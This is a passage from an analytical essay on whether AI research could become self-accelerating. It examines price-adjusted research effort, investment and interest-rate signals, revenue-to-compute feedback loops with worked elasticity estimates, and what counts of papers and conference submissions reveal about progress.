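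growth in research effort = growth in research spending − growth in input prices

If a laboratory's wage bill rises by 50 per cent only because salaries have risen by 50 per cent, it employs the same researchers as before and its research effort has not grown. The return on research is progress divided by effort, so it falls when real spending rises and progress stays the same.

Two hypothetical developers each triple their research effort in a year. One also triples its algorithmic efficiency, while the other raises it by 50%. The table shows growth in natural logarithms, which suit quantities that multiply from year to year.

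| | Efficiency triples | Efficiency rises by half |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in research effort | ln 3 = 1.10 | ln 3 = 1.10 |
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | ln 3 = 1.10 | ln 1.5 = 0.41 |
| Return to research | 1 | 0.37 |

If the other two elasticities in the threshold condition multiply to 1.2 at both developers, the full product is 1.2 for one, which is above the threshold of 1, and 0.44 for the other, which is far below it. If both developers also pay the same prices, their research spending has still grown by the same amount.

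Real estimates of efficiency growth vary at least as widely. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that effort grows roughly threefold a year, based on two- to threefold growth in staff at leading developers and about 3.3-fold growth in the stock of AI chips. In the studies they collect, estimates of yearly gains in algorithmic efficiency range from 1.5-fold, for the first stage of training in small models, to tenfold, for the whole process of building a model. With effort tripling, those gains would imply returns of 0.37 and 2.1. Better accounts from developers would make the estimate of effort growth more precise but would not narrow the range of estimated efficiency gains.

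Correcting for prices is also hard because no ready-made price index fits AI research. Compute usually gets cheaper quickly, while wages do not. AI chips have historically become about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year, but Epoch AI reports that tight supply in 2026 raised the hourly price of using a chip by about 30 per cent. Suppose a developer triples its research spending, splits it equally between staff and compute, and pays 10 per cent higher wages. Its efficiency also triples.

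| | Compute gets 30% more cost-effective | Compute gets 30% dearer |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in research effort | 3.3-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Return to research | 0.93 | 1.19 |

The two columns have the same budget and progress and differ only in the price of compute. Competition for staff has a similar effect. When Meta offered top researchers enormous pay packages, the industry's research spending rose, but researchers who changed employers did not add to the number of people doing the work.

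AI labour is a newer complication in measuring research effort. Coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers has recently doubled about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on what share of any developer's research spending goes on running such agents. Even a small share could matter. If agents made up 2 per cent of spending and their use doubled monthly while all other inputs tripled over the year, effort would grow at a yearly rate of 1.24 instead of 1.10. A tripling of efficiency would then imply a return of 0.88 instead of 1.

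### When ideas get harder to find

When research effort rises but progress stays steady, it suggests that research is getting harder, and economists have found this in many fields. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues, 2020) estimates the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers. Keeping Moore's law on schedule took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. In the US economy as a whole, research productivity, meaning growth per effective researcher, halved about every 13 years. Research productivity also fell in medicine and in work on crop yields.

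But research can get much harder and still have a high return. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while research effort doubled only a little over four times. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a return of about 5. For the US economy as a whole, the same paper's estimates imply a return of roughly a third.

Chip research therefore had a much higher return than the 1 in the example above, yet it never took off on its own. If Yudkowsky's guess about Intel's engineers was right, better computers sped up chip research only slightly, so the high return was multiplied by a very small elasticity at that step of the loop. A rising budget with steady progress is evidence about how hard research has become, but not about how much AI helps with it.

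### The case for investment as an indicator

Investment figures are most useful for estimating dates. OpenAI's data-centre capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that its computing power rose about 17-fold. OpenAI has committed to spending roughly $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times its 2025 budget. More throughput makes every level of capability arrive sooner, but it cancels out of the threshold condition, so it doesn't affect whether that condition is met. Investment also gives some advance notice, because companies order chips and begin construction well before researchers can use the capacity.

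Spending may also strengthen feedback by easing a shortage of chips, which rising prices for chip time suggest exists. However, customers compete with researchers for new capacity. According to reported figures, OpenAI's total compute bill rose about 2.4-fold between 2024 and 2025, while its projected R&D compute spending rose only 1.8-fold. A market-wide shortage doesn't show that experiments are being held up for lack of chips, or that new chips would go to them.

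Investment might also reveal what well-informed people believe, since investors have money at stake and sometimes see documents that outsiders don't. Some developers say explicitly what they hope to do with the money. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as making recursive self-improvement, or "closing the loop", its core business plan. If investors had studied that plan and judged it likely to work soon, their investment would be useful evidence about how close recursive self-improvement is.

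A share price is a poor place to look for this forecast, because it combines the chance of success with the size of the profits and the company's share of them. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, proposed looking at real interest rates instead, meaning interest rates after inflation. (EMH stands for the efficient-market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect what investors know.) They argued that people who expect AI to make them much richer have less reason to save, and so do people who expect it to kill them. Either belief should push real rates up. In a standard simplified model,

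real interest rate ≈ ρ + θg + δ

where ρ is impatience, g is expected growth in consumption, θ measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer, and δ is the yearly risk of extinction. With ρ at 1 per cent, θ at 1, growth at 2 per cent and no extinction risk, the rate is 3 per cent. If people instead expected growth of 30 per cent, it would be 31 per cent. If growth stayed at 2 per cent but people saw a 3 per cent yearly risk of extinction, it would be 6 per cent.

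Long-term real interest rates were low in early 2023, so the three economists concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. Interest rates are a useful check on stock market enthusiasm because a forecast of explosive growth should affect the price of 30-year bonds as well as Nvidia shares.

One reply is that bond markets may be slow to correct such a mistake. Someone who expects transformative AI in 15 years can bet on higher rates, but earns nothing until other investors agree, and may run out of money first. Another is that workers who expect to lose their jobs to AI rather than share in its gains may save more, which would push rates down even if total output were about to rise sharply.

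*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) looked at US bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In an economic model like the one above, that would mean investors had lowered their growth forecasts or come to see extreme outcomes, good or bad, as less likely. It seems odd that impressive new AI models would have made people expect less from AI, so the economic model may be leaving something out.

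Borrowing for data centres can also raise interest rates by itself. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. A rise in real rates could therefore reflect the building boom rather than beliefs about where AI is heading.

Even if bond investors forecast perfectly, interest rates would reflect economic growth rather than self-sustaining acceleration in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. Narrow capabilities could accelerate for some time without much effect on growth. In that case, interest rates would stay low even after AI research had passed the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. Rates could also rise without AI research reaching that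 threshold, if ordinary AI progress were enough to transform the economy.

### Revenue, rivalry and earlier booms

Investors have good reasons to fund AI developers even if they never expect self-sustaining acceleration. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion to more than $40 billion in the year to August 2026, as You and Bye report in *An update on AI's most important number* (2026). Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 14 times as much as a year earlier. Its compute and infrastructure costs fell from 201 per cent of revenue to 55 per cent over the same period, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. A company with that record would attract capital in other industries too. Whether such revenue is itself part of the feedback loop is a separate question.

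Rivalry can raise spending even when everyone thinks recursive self-improvement is far away. OpenAI has pitched investors on its lead in compute over Anthropic, as taekim reports in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't close the loop. That claim gives investors a reason to pay for the attempt, but it doesn't make success more likely.

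Investors may also spend large sums on an outcome they think unlikely if the payoff would be big enough. Anthropic's prospectus implies a potential market of about $40 trillion, the company's estimate of the value of the world's knowledge work in 2025. Ignoring costs and delays, a 2 per cent chance of earning that amount once would be worth $800 billion. By coincidence, Anthropic has signed agreements worth up to $807 billion for compute, chips and data centres over the coming decade, according to a New York Times tally cited by The Indian Express. Some of those agreements are conditional. Someone who saw a 10 per cent chance of earning $8 trillion would be willing to spend just as much as someone who saw a 2 per cent chance of earning $40 trillion.

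Some shareholders are less confident than the managers who set these budgets. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Google, Amazon and Meta together generated $36.4 billion in free cash in the third quarter of 2025 but used up $45.2 billion a year later. Shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell by 13 per cent after it published its results. Slower growth in its search business contributed, so the fall isn't clear evidence of doubts about AI spending, but it hardly suggests that investors expect an imminent takeoff.

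Investors can also share the same mistake. In the late 1990s, telecoms companies laid vast amounts of optical fibre while repeating a claim that internet traffic doubled every hundred days, which is more than twelvefold growth a year. The claim had been roughly true for part of 1995 and 1996, but Coffman and Odlyzko (1998) found in *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* that growth had since slowed to a doubling about once a year. The internet did change the economy, but much of the fibre lay unused for years. Thousands of investors had relied on the same outdated number, so the amount they spent added very little independent evidence for it.

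A slowdown in investment could reveal more than the boom, because it would show whether progress can keep accelerating without more outside input. Epoch AI doubts that the current growth can last. If OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20 per cent of the world's AI compute, and their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples, they will have about 80 per cent of the total within five years. After that, they could keep quadrupling only if worldwide capex more than doubled every year, which would require AI to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

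A slowdown would not settle the matter at once, however, because even a flat capex budget keeps adding chips for years.

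## Can investment itself be part of the feedback loop?

Investment is part of the feedback loop if AI progress generates the money being invested. A better model earns more, the developer spends the extra income on chips, and the chips help it build an even better model. You and Bye describe this as the compute feedback loop, and Todd tracks revenue in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* partly because it pays for compute. Unlike the steady outside source in the example of the two neutron piles, this money grows as AI improves.

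Compute bought with AI revenue is part of the feedback loop, which is the best reason not to dismiss investment figures. A developer that would fall short of the threshold with a fixed stock of chips could therefore pass it by reinvesting its income.

### When several stocks feed one another

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) extend growth models like Jones's to several research sectors at once. In their model, research and automation in one sector make research in the others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic loops together outweigh the diminishing returns to ideas.

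Cunningham and colleagues apply the result to five stocks: algorithmic efficiency, training compute, data, compute for experiments, and compute for running AI systems that do research. They arrange the elasticities in a square table, or matrix. Each entry is the percentage by which the yearly addition to one stock rises when another stock grows by one per cent.

An example with two stocks, algorithmic efficiency and training compute, shows how investment can be part of the loop. The earlier laboratory that fell short of the threshold had a self-feedback elasticity of 0.5 and a core loop of 0.4, and 1 per cent more algorithmic efficiency raised its models' capability by 2 per cent. The example assumes that 1 per cent more training compute also raises capability by 2 per cent, and that a 2 per cent gain in capability increases the compute the laboratory can afford to add each year by 0.3 per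 cent.

| | Effect of 1% more efficiency | Effect of 1% more training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly improvement in efficiency | +0.9% | +0.4% |
| Yearly addition of compute | +0.3% | +0.3% |

If compute stays fixed, 1 per cent more efficiency raises the yearly improvement in efficiency by only 0.9 per cent, so efficiency's growth rate falls. If efficiency stays fixed, the growth rate of compute falls even faster. But if efficiency rises by 1 per cent and compute by 0.4 per cent, the yearly improvement in efficiency rises by 0.9 + 0.16 = 1.06 per cent, and the yearly addition of compute rises by 0.3 + 0.12 = 0.42 per cent. Both growth rates then rise, because each yearly addition has grown by a larger percentage than the total it adds to.

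The factor of about 1.06 is the matrix's dominant, or largest, eigenvalue. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a particular mix of changes while keeping its proportions the same. Davidson and colleagues show that acceleration sustains itself when the dominant eigenvalue is above 1. The same test works when the rows stand for different developers.

They also ran a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. Full automation of software research, together with 5 per cent automation in other sectors, led to a singularity within six years. The result held even with bottlenecks, as long as task automation advanced fast enough. The simulation starts from a level of automation that developers have not reached, so it is weaker evidence for any date than for the claim that a little automation outside software can matter.

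### Three channels

Cunningham and colleagues express the eigenvalue test as a sum of three feedback loops. In the core loop, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. In the indirect economic loop, more capable AI brings in money for training compute and data, which make AI more capable again. This loop could run even if algorithms never improved. In the direct economic loop, better algorithms make AI more capable and so increase income, which buys compute for experiments and for AI researchers, leading to better algorithms.

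In symbols, acceleration sustains itself if

ε(I,C) × ε(C,A) ÷ σ
\+ ε(Y,C) × [ε(C,T) + ε(C,D)]
\+ ε(C,A) × ε(Y,C) × [ε(I,E) + ε(I,K)] ÷ σ
\> 1

Here ε(Y,C) is the elasticity of Y with respect to C, and the other elasticities are written the same way. A is algorithmic efficiency, I is its yearly improvement, C is capability, and Y is income. T is training compute, D is data, E is experimental compute, and K is the compute that runs AI researchers. The divisor σ is one minus the self-feedback elasticity, which matches hardening in Burtsev's model.

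In the two-stock example, the core loop contributes 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8 and the indirect loop 0.3, for a total of 1.1. This total passes 1 at the same point as the eigenvalue, though the two are not otherwise equal. If the laboratory also bought experimental compute, and one per cent more compute raised the yearly improvement by 0.2 per cent, the direct loop would add 0.3 × 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.12.

If capability had no effect on income, both economic channels would disappear, leaving only the core loop. The formula also assumes that one per cent more income raises yearly additions of compute and data by one per cent each. Income can mean the output of a whole economy or the revenue of a single company. Cunningham and colleagues consider it obvious that feedback through company revenue is already happening.

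### A rough estimate from revenue

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI progress, fitted the leading AI developer's annualised revenue to capability. In that fit, revenue grew tenfold for every 15-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

To turn this into an elasticity, Cunningham and colleagues' scale is convenient. They define capability as the exponential of the ECI, so one per cent more capability is about a hundredth of a point. The elasticity of revenue with respect to capability is then ln 10 ÷ 15, or 0.154. On the same scale, they put the elasticity of capability with respect to training compute at about 6.5, from a regression of ECI scores on the logarithm of compute. Leaving out data, the indirect loop has a strength of

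0.154 × 6.5 = 1.00

Increasing training compute tenfold adds about 15 ECI points (6.5 × ln 10). A 15-point gain has coincided with a tenfold increase in revenue, which would pay for ten times the compute.

Taken literally, a value of 1.00 would put the indirect loop at the threshold by itself, and any contribution from the core loop would push the total above it. But this value comes only from combining two published figures. Cunningham and colleagues leave an estimate of the full condition to future work, and there are several reasons to think 1.00 is too high.

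Revenue also grows because more people adopt existing AI. You and Bye expect that revenue would almost certainly keep growing for a while even if model progress stopped tomorrow. If this adoption accounted for half of revenue growth, measured in logarithms, the loop's strength would be 0.5.

Revenue may also rise in jumps when models become good enough for a new use. OpenAI took in $28 million in 2022, reached an annualised $1 billion in 2023 after launching ChatGPT, and roughly tripled its revenue in 2024. You and Bye suggest that coding agents may have caused a similar jump since late 2025. An average that includes such a jump poorly predicts how much revenue the next 15 points will bring.

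The leading developer can also grow by taking customers from its rivals. Todd points out that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, and that Anthropic's growth might slow once it had caught up. Combining the two companies' revenue removes the effect of customers switching between them, but not the effect of adoption. The next table repeats the calculation with other growth rates. It uses Epoch AI's estimate that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024 for the combined figures, and the AI Futures Project's figure of 15 points a year for that group's median estimate of current growth.

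| Revenue | Growth | Elasticity | Strength of indirect loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading developer, past fit | 10-fold per 15 points | 0.154 | 1.00 |
| Leading developer, estimated current rate | 5- to 7-fold a year | 0.107 to 0.130 | 0.70 to 0.84 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 | 4.7-fold a year | 0.111 | 0.72 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, 2026 to August | 7.5-fold a year | 0.144 | 0.94 |

At a strength of 0.72, doubling the stock of compute raises the yearly addition by about 65 per cent, so the growth rate of the stock falls by nearly a fifth. At 0.94, the growth rate falls by only about 4 per cent. The higher figure for 2026 might mean the loop is getting stronger, but the jump from coding agents would also raise the figure.

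Some of the causation could run in the opposite direction. A developer with more chips can serve more customers with the same model. Todd thought Anthropic could not sustain its annualised 81-fold growth of early 2026 because there wasn't enough compute. The AI Futures Project warns that its fit ignores changes in profit margins and in the share of compute that developers use to serve customers. If more chips raise both revenue and capability, the two will rise together even if neither has much effect on the other.

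### From revenue to compute

Compute also doesn't have to grow in proportion to revenue. Anthropic's revenue rose about 14-fold in the year to the first half of 2026, but its compute and infrastructure costs fell as a share of revenue, which implies that they rose only about 3.8-fold. A year earlier it was spending twice what it earned, so outside money must have paid for much of the compute before revenue grew.

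Cunningham and colleagues suggest that Y can also stand for a developer's whole budget for compute, data and researchers, whether the money comes from customers or investors. This reading fits this situation better. If we use Anthropic's compute bill as a stand-in for that budget, and assume its models improved by 14 ECI points in the year, the elasticity is ln 3.8 ÷ 14, or 0.095. Multiplying this by 6.5 gives a loop strength of 0.62. If the price of chip time had also risen by 30 per cent, as market prices did in early 2026, the same bill would have bought only 2.9 times as much compute, and the loop strength would be 0.50.

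Even these lower figures are based on the assumption that capability gains caused the entire increase in the bill. Money is part of the loop only to the extent that capability gains attract it, and investors might have provided some of it anyway, for instance because a rival was raising more.

Expectations make this harder to judge. Wachter and Wachter (2026) use capital expenditure by five firms, which rose from $155 billion in 2022 to a forecast $755 billion in 2026, to infer what the companies must expect from AI. They find that this spending implies an expected boom that would multiply productivity in the AI sector by about 2.7. Their calculation assumes the companies chose their budgets sensibly. A productivity boom of that size could also happen without any feedback from AI into AI research.

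Investors who expect progress fund it before it arrives. If a new model is as good as they predicted, its release may bring in no new money, even though they would have withdrawn some if the model had been worse. A study based only on budgets after each release could therefore miss a strong feedback loop.

### What limits the loop

The economic loop is slower than the core loop. A developer can put a better training method into its next model, whereas revenue must first be spent on chips, buildings and power connections. The longer delay does not change the threshold, but it slows amplification above it. In the earlier example with a reproduction number of 1.2 and unlimited throughput, a lead doubles in 1.9 years when each round of feedback takes six months. If earning the money and building the data centre stretched each round to two years, doubling would take 7.6 years.

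A slow feedback loop can still be strong. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates that, after that automation, software feedback alone would have about a 50 per cent chance of sustaining acceleration, compared with about 65 per cent for better chip technology alone and about 80 per cent for producing more chips alone. These figures are judgements, not measurements, but their order makes sense. A second factory for the same chips needs no new discovery, so it avoids the problem of ideas getting harder to find. Similarly, Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production across the economy would dramatically raise growth by itself, while automating research might not.

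Factories and data centres also need land, electricity and permission. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in The Economist that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and projects worth $85 billion over three years. That is little compared with the more than $700 billion that four companies expect to spend in 2026 alone, so opposition has slowed the loop but not come close to stopping it. Scarce chips may matter more. When supply can't keep up with demand, some of the extra revenue goes to higher prices for compute instead of more compute, although Todd notes that higher prices also encourage companies to build more data centres.

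Investors' patience matters most to developers that spend more than they earn. If funding had stopped in early 2025, Anthropic would have had to halve its compute bill to keep it within revenue, even before paying its staff. By the first half of 2026, its revenue could cover the bill. The loop had become less dependent on investors, but a developer that plans to triple its compute every year may still need them, because it has to pay for chips before it can earn revenue from them.

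The size of the economy is a harder limit. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) notes that inputs can't grow exponentially for long, though investment showed no sign of slowing at the time. In Epoch AI's discussion *AI in 2040*, one speaker expects compute growth to fall below its rate of about fivefold a year within two years, and suspects it already has.

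Cunningham and colleagues cite a forthcoming essay by Halperin on the problem of running "out of GDP", meaning that productivity may grow too slowly to support ever larger investments in AI research. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic is around a thousandth of the world economy, according to You and Bye, which implies a world economy of roughly $100 trillion. If the four companies' capital expenditure grew from $730 billion by 84 per cent a year, it would reach a tenth of today's world economy in a little over four years and all of it in about eight. Spending growth must slow before then unless AI makes the economy grow much faster.

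There is little sign so far that investment is part of the feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, they expected AI to raise output by 0.8 per cent over the next three. If the ECI rises by 42 points in that time, the elasticity of output with respect to capability is about 0.0002, and the indirect loop through the whole economy has a strength of about 0.001. The executives may well be underestimating AI, and new companies could add output that existing firms don't foresee. But even if the executives' forecast is a hundred times too low, the strength is only about 0.1.

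The company loop can be hundreds of times as strong as the loop through the whole economy because AI developers are gaining a larger share of an economy that AI has barely enlarged. Their share is still tiny, so this can continue for some time, but not indefinitely. As their share grows, the company loop must weaken towards the strength of the economy-wide loop. Reinvested revenue could therefore produce only a temporary burst of growth, unless AI has begun to raise economic output on a large scale by then.

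### The investment figure that would help

The useful statistic is how much additional budget a given gain in capability brings. Suppose two developers each raise their compute budget from $20 billion to $60 billion in a year, while their models improve by 14 ECI points. One has a government grant that would have provided the $60 billion however capable its models were, so its indirect loop is zero. The other would have had only $25 billion if its models had not improved, so its capability gain multiplied its budget by 2.4. That gives an elasticity of ln 2.4 ÷ 14, or 0.063, and an indirect loop of about 0.41. Both developers have the same total spending and the same spending growth, so neither figure is enough to measure the loop.

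The $25 billion is hard to estimate because nobody observes the budget a developer would have had with a worse model. One way to estimate it is to study releases that turn out better or worse than expected. Suppose a model scores five ECI points more than forecasters predicted, and the developer's planned compute budget then rises by 20 per cent more than the budgets of similar rivals. If nothing else set the developer apart, the elasticity would be ln 1.2 ÷ 5, or about 0.036. Cunningham and colleagues also want to know how changes in capability affect developers' financing costs, for both shares and debt. Cheaper finance after a surprisingly good model would be evidence that investors' money is part of the loop.

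## What does the volume of published research reveal?

Counts of AI papers, conference submissions and patents show roughly how active the field is and which topics it covers. They are a poor guide to how fast AI improves, and a worse one to whether those improvements speed up later research. A few innovations account for most of the measured efficiency gains, and the leading developers publish less and less about how they build their models.

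### What the counts include

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts about 258,000 AI publications in 2024, up from 102,000 in 2013. Growth averaged about 9 per cent a year over that period and was 6.3 per cent in 2024. The figure covers English-language computer science publications in OpenAlex, an open database of scholarly work. An automatic classifier picks out those about AI, mainly from their titles and abstracts. A survey article, a book chapter and a paper on a new training method each add one to the total. About 62,500 of the 2024 publications were in preprint repositories, which don't require peer review.

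The number of published papers has grown much more slowly than research effort at the leading developers. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this effort roughly triples every year, which on a logarithmic scale is 18 times as fast as the number of papers grew in 2024. Most of the extra effort therefore doesn't show up in the paper count.

Patent offices granted 131,121 AI patents in 2024, 8.2 per cent more than in 2023, according to Stanford HAI. China accounted for 74 per cent and the United States for 12 per cent, although American patents receive more than half of all citations to AI patents. Many AI patents cover uses of AI in other industries. Denmark's, for example, are concentrated in wind power and other energy technology. Stanford HAI describes three patents. One covers allocating computing resources in a cluster, which could conceivably help a laboratory run more experiments,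 and the others cover hazard maps and headset displays.

Conference submissions are more up to date. The table combines figures for the main tracks of three large conferences from NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), a fact sheet from ICML (2026) and the Computer Vision Foundation's *CVPR 2026 Fields 16,000+ Paper Submissions on Technical Advances in AI* (2026). The ICML figures for 2025 come from an official email quoted in a forum thread, *ICML 2025 Review Results are Coming! Fair or a Total Disaster?*

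| Conference | Submissions | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025 | 21,575 | 5,290 | 24.5% |
| ICML 2025 | 12,107 | 3,260 | 26.9% |
| ICML 2026 | 24,661 | 6,552 | 26.6% |
| CVPR 2026 | 16,092 | 4,089 | 25.4% |

NeurIPS submissions more than doubled in five years, from 9,467 in 2020, and ICML submissions doubled between 2025 and 2026. ICML's 2025 figure leaves out papers that the organisers rejected without review, and its 2026 figure may include them, but the number of accepted papers also doubled. It seems unlikely that machine learning researchers had twice as many good ideas in 2026 as in 2025. A conference that accepts about a quarter of submissions will accept twice as many papers when submissions double, whether or not the papers are as good as before.

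Submission totals also count some papers several times, because authors often send a rejected paper to the next conference. If a quarter of papers are accepted at each attempt and authors always try again, the average paper is submitted four times. If authors resubmit only half of their rejected papers, the average falls to 1.6. The totals could therefore rise just because authors resubmit more often, without any increase in research.

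### More papers from the same authors

Some of the growth in papers comes from authors who use language models to write faster. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv (physics, mathematics, computer science and other fields), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social science and law).

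The researchers had a language model rewrite abstracts from before 2023, then compared the vocabulary of the two versions to learn what AI-assisted text looks like. They counted an author as an adopter from the first paper whose abstract showed enough signs of AI help. They then compared each adopter's output before and after that date with the output of similar authors who hadn't adopted.

Adoption of large language models was associated with a 36 per cent increase in researchers' output on arXiv, 53 per cent on bioRxiv and 60 per cent on SSRN. The increase was largest, at up to 89 per cent, for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, who are less likely to be native English speakers. This suggests that much of the gain came from faster writing rather than faster research.

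Kusumegi and colleagues found no matching rise in quality. Among papers written without AI help, those with more complex prose were more likely to reach a peer-reviewed journal or conference, but among AI-assisted papers they were less likely to. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, another machine learning conference, followed the same pattern. Polished writing therefore no longer helps readers pick out the good papers, though this doesn't prove that the additional papers were worse on average.

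The study doesn't establish that language models caused the increase. An author in a productive spell submits more papers, giving the detector more chances to flag one, which could make adopting language models appear to raise output more than it does. The estimates also exclude the core fields of AI research, because Kusumegi and colleagues wanted to separate the effect of the tools from the boom in AI research itself.

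Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a broader definition of AI use and found a similar contrast between individual output and collective progress. Their study, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, covered tens of millions of papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI methods published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, but AI-assisted research covered a range of topics nearly 5 per cent narrower. More productive scientists may be quicker to take up new methods, so the threefold difference probably overstates AI's effect on their output.

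In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, the programme chairs of the AI conference ICML, describe growing concern about submissions that "do not necessarily advance the field", a problem they think generative AI has made worse. They introduced measures against "thinly sliced contributions", meaning large numbers of papers with small variations on one theme. In June 2026 NeurIPS, another AI conference, announced that its track for position papers, which argue for a point of view, would ask for proof that humans had done a substantial part of the work on 123 submissions, or 12.7 per cent.

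If half the researchers in a field adopted language models and each wrote 36 per cent more papers, the field's output would rise by 18 per cent with no new researchers. Submissions to CVPR rose by 24 per cent between 2025 and 2026. Nobody has measured how much of that increase came from AI assistance, but an effect of this size could account for most of it.

### Do larger fields advance faster?

A field might not advance faster by publishing more papers, even if they were as good as the old ones, because researchers can only read so much. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) tested this with 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects, comparing how citations were distributed in years when a subject produced few papers and in years when it produced many.

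Citations became more concentrated as fields grew. When electrical and electronic engineering produced about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1 per cent of papers received 8.6 per cent of the citations, and this share rose to 16.7 per cent at 100,000 papers a year. The list of most-cited papers also changed less from year to year in large fields. Chu and Evans suggest that readers faced with too many new papers rely on well-known work, which makes it harder for new ideas to get attention.

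AI now produces more than twice as many papers a year as the largest field in that example, although the two counts use different databases. AI's recent history only partly fits the theory. The Transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, appeared in 2017, when AI was already producing more than 100,000 papers a year. It replaced the previous designs within a few years. Chu and Evans allow for such cases, since they found that the few new papers that become highly cited in a large field tend to do so quickly rather than gradually. Citations are also an imperfect measure of progress, because authors may cite a famous paper out of habit while working on something new.

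Park, Leahey and Funk (2023) looked for a decline in originality more directly in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, which analysed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents with a measure called the CD index. A paper's index is the average score of all later papers that cite it or any of its references. A later paper scores +1 if it cites the original paper but none of its references, −1 if it cites the original and at least one of them, and 0 if it cites only the references. If six later papers cite only the original, two cite both and two cite only the references, the index is (6 − 2) ÷ 10 = 0.4. A high value suggests that the paper made earlier work less relevant.

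Between 1945 and 2010, the average index fell by more than 90 per cent in every broad field of science. But the number of highly disruptive papers stayed roughly constant while the total grew enormously. If these figures are taken at face value, the additional papers brought almost no additional breakthroughs.

Much of this decline may come from gaps in the data. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, point out that a paper with no recorded references gets the maximum score of 1 once anyone cites it, because no later paper can be counted as citing its references. Most of these papers did have references. Such records are more common for older papers, and Holst and colleagues attribute the reported decline to them. Park, Leahey and Funk have replied that a significant decline remains even without these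 records.

Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024) describe another problem in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation*. Reference lists have grown longer, so a later paper is more likely to share a reference with the original paper. This lowers the index even if science is as original as ever. The size of the decline is therefore in dispute, and the data end before modern AI. Bloom and colleagues provide better evidence that more research need not mean faster progress. They found that research productivity has fallen in many fields, and they measured results such as crop yields and transistor counts instead of citations.

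### Two innovations among a million papers

For AI itself, the most relevant evidence is about algorithmic efficiency. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that language models needed about 22,000 times less training compute in 2023 than in 2012 to reach the same performance. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to identify which innovations produced that gain.

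The researchers first took a small Transformer, replaced one modern component at a time with an older version or a common alternative, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a fixed level of accuracy. Most replacements changed the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the changes they tested, including the switch to the Transformer, made the model 7.9 times as efficient as the older design. If the separate gains had multiplied, the factor would have been 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped.

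They then tested whether the gains depended on scale by training Transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network that processes text one step at a time, at several sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold at low accuracy to 29-fold at higher accuracy. Extrapolating to the amounts of compute developers used in 2023 gives the following breakdown.

| Innovation | Gain in efficiency | Share of total, in logarithms |
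|---|---|---|
| Switch from LSTMs to Transformers | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and training data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| The other innovations in the estimate | 2.6-fold | 12% |

Two innovations account for 88 per cent of an estimated 3,360-fold gain. Over roughly the same years, researchers published more than a million AI papers. One of the two innovations, a better balance between model size and training data, came from a 2022 DeepMind paper known as Chinchilla after its model. It replaced the advice in a 2020 OpenAI paper, and later researchers traced that earlier advice to small test models and other flaws in the experiments. A paper count weights both papers equally, although much of the later one's value came from correcting the earlier one.

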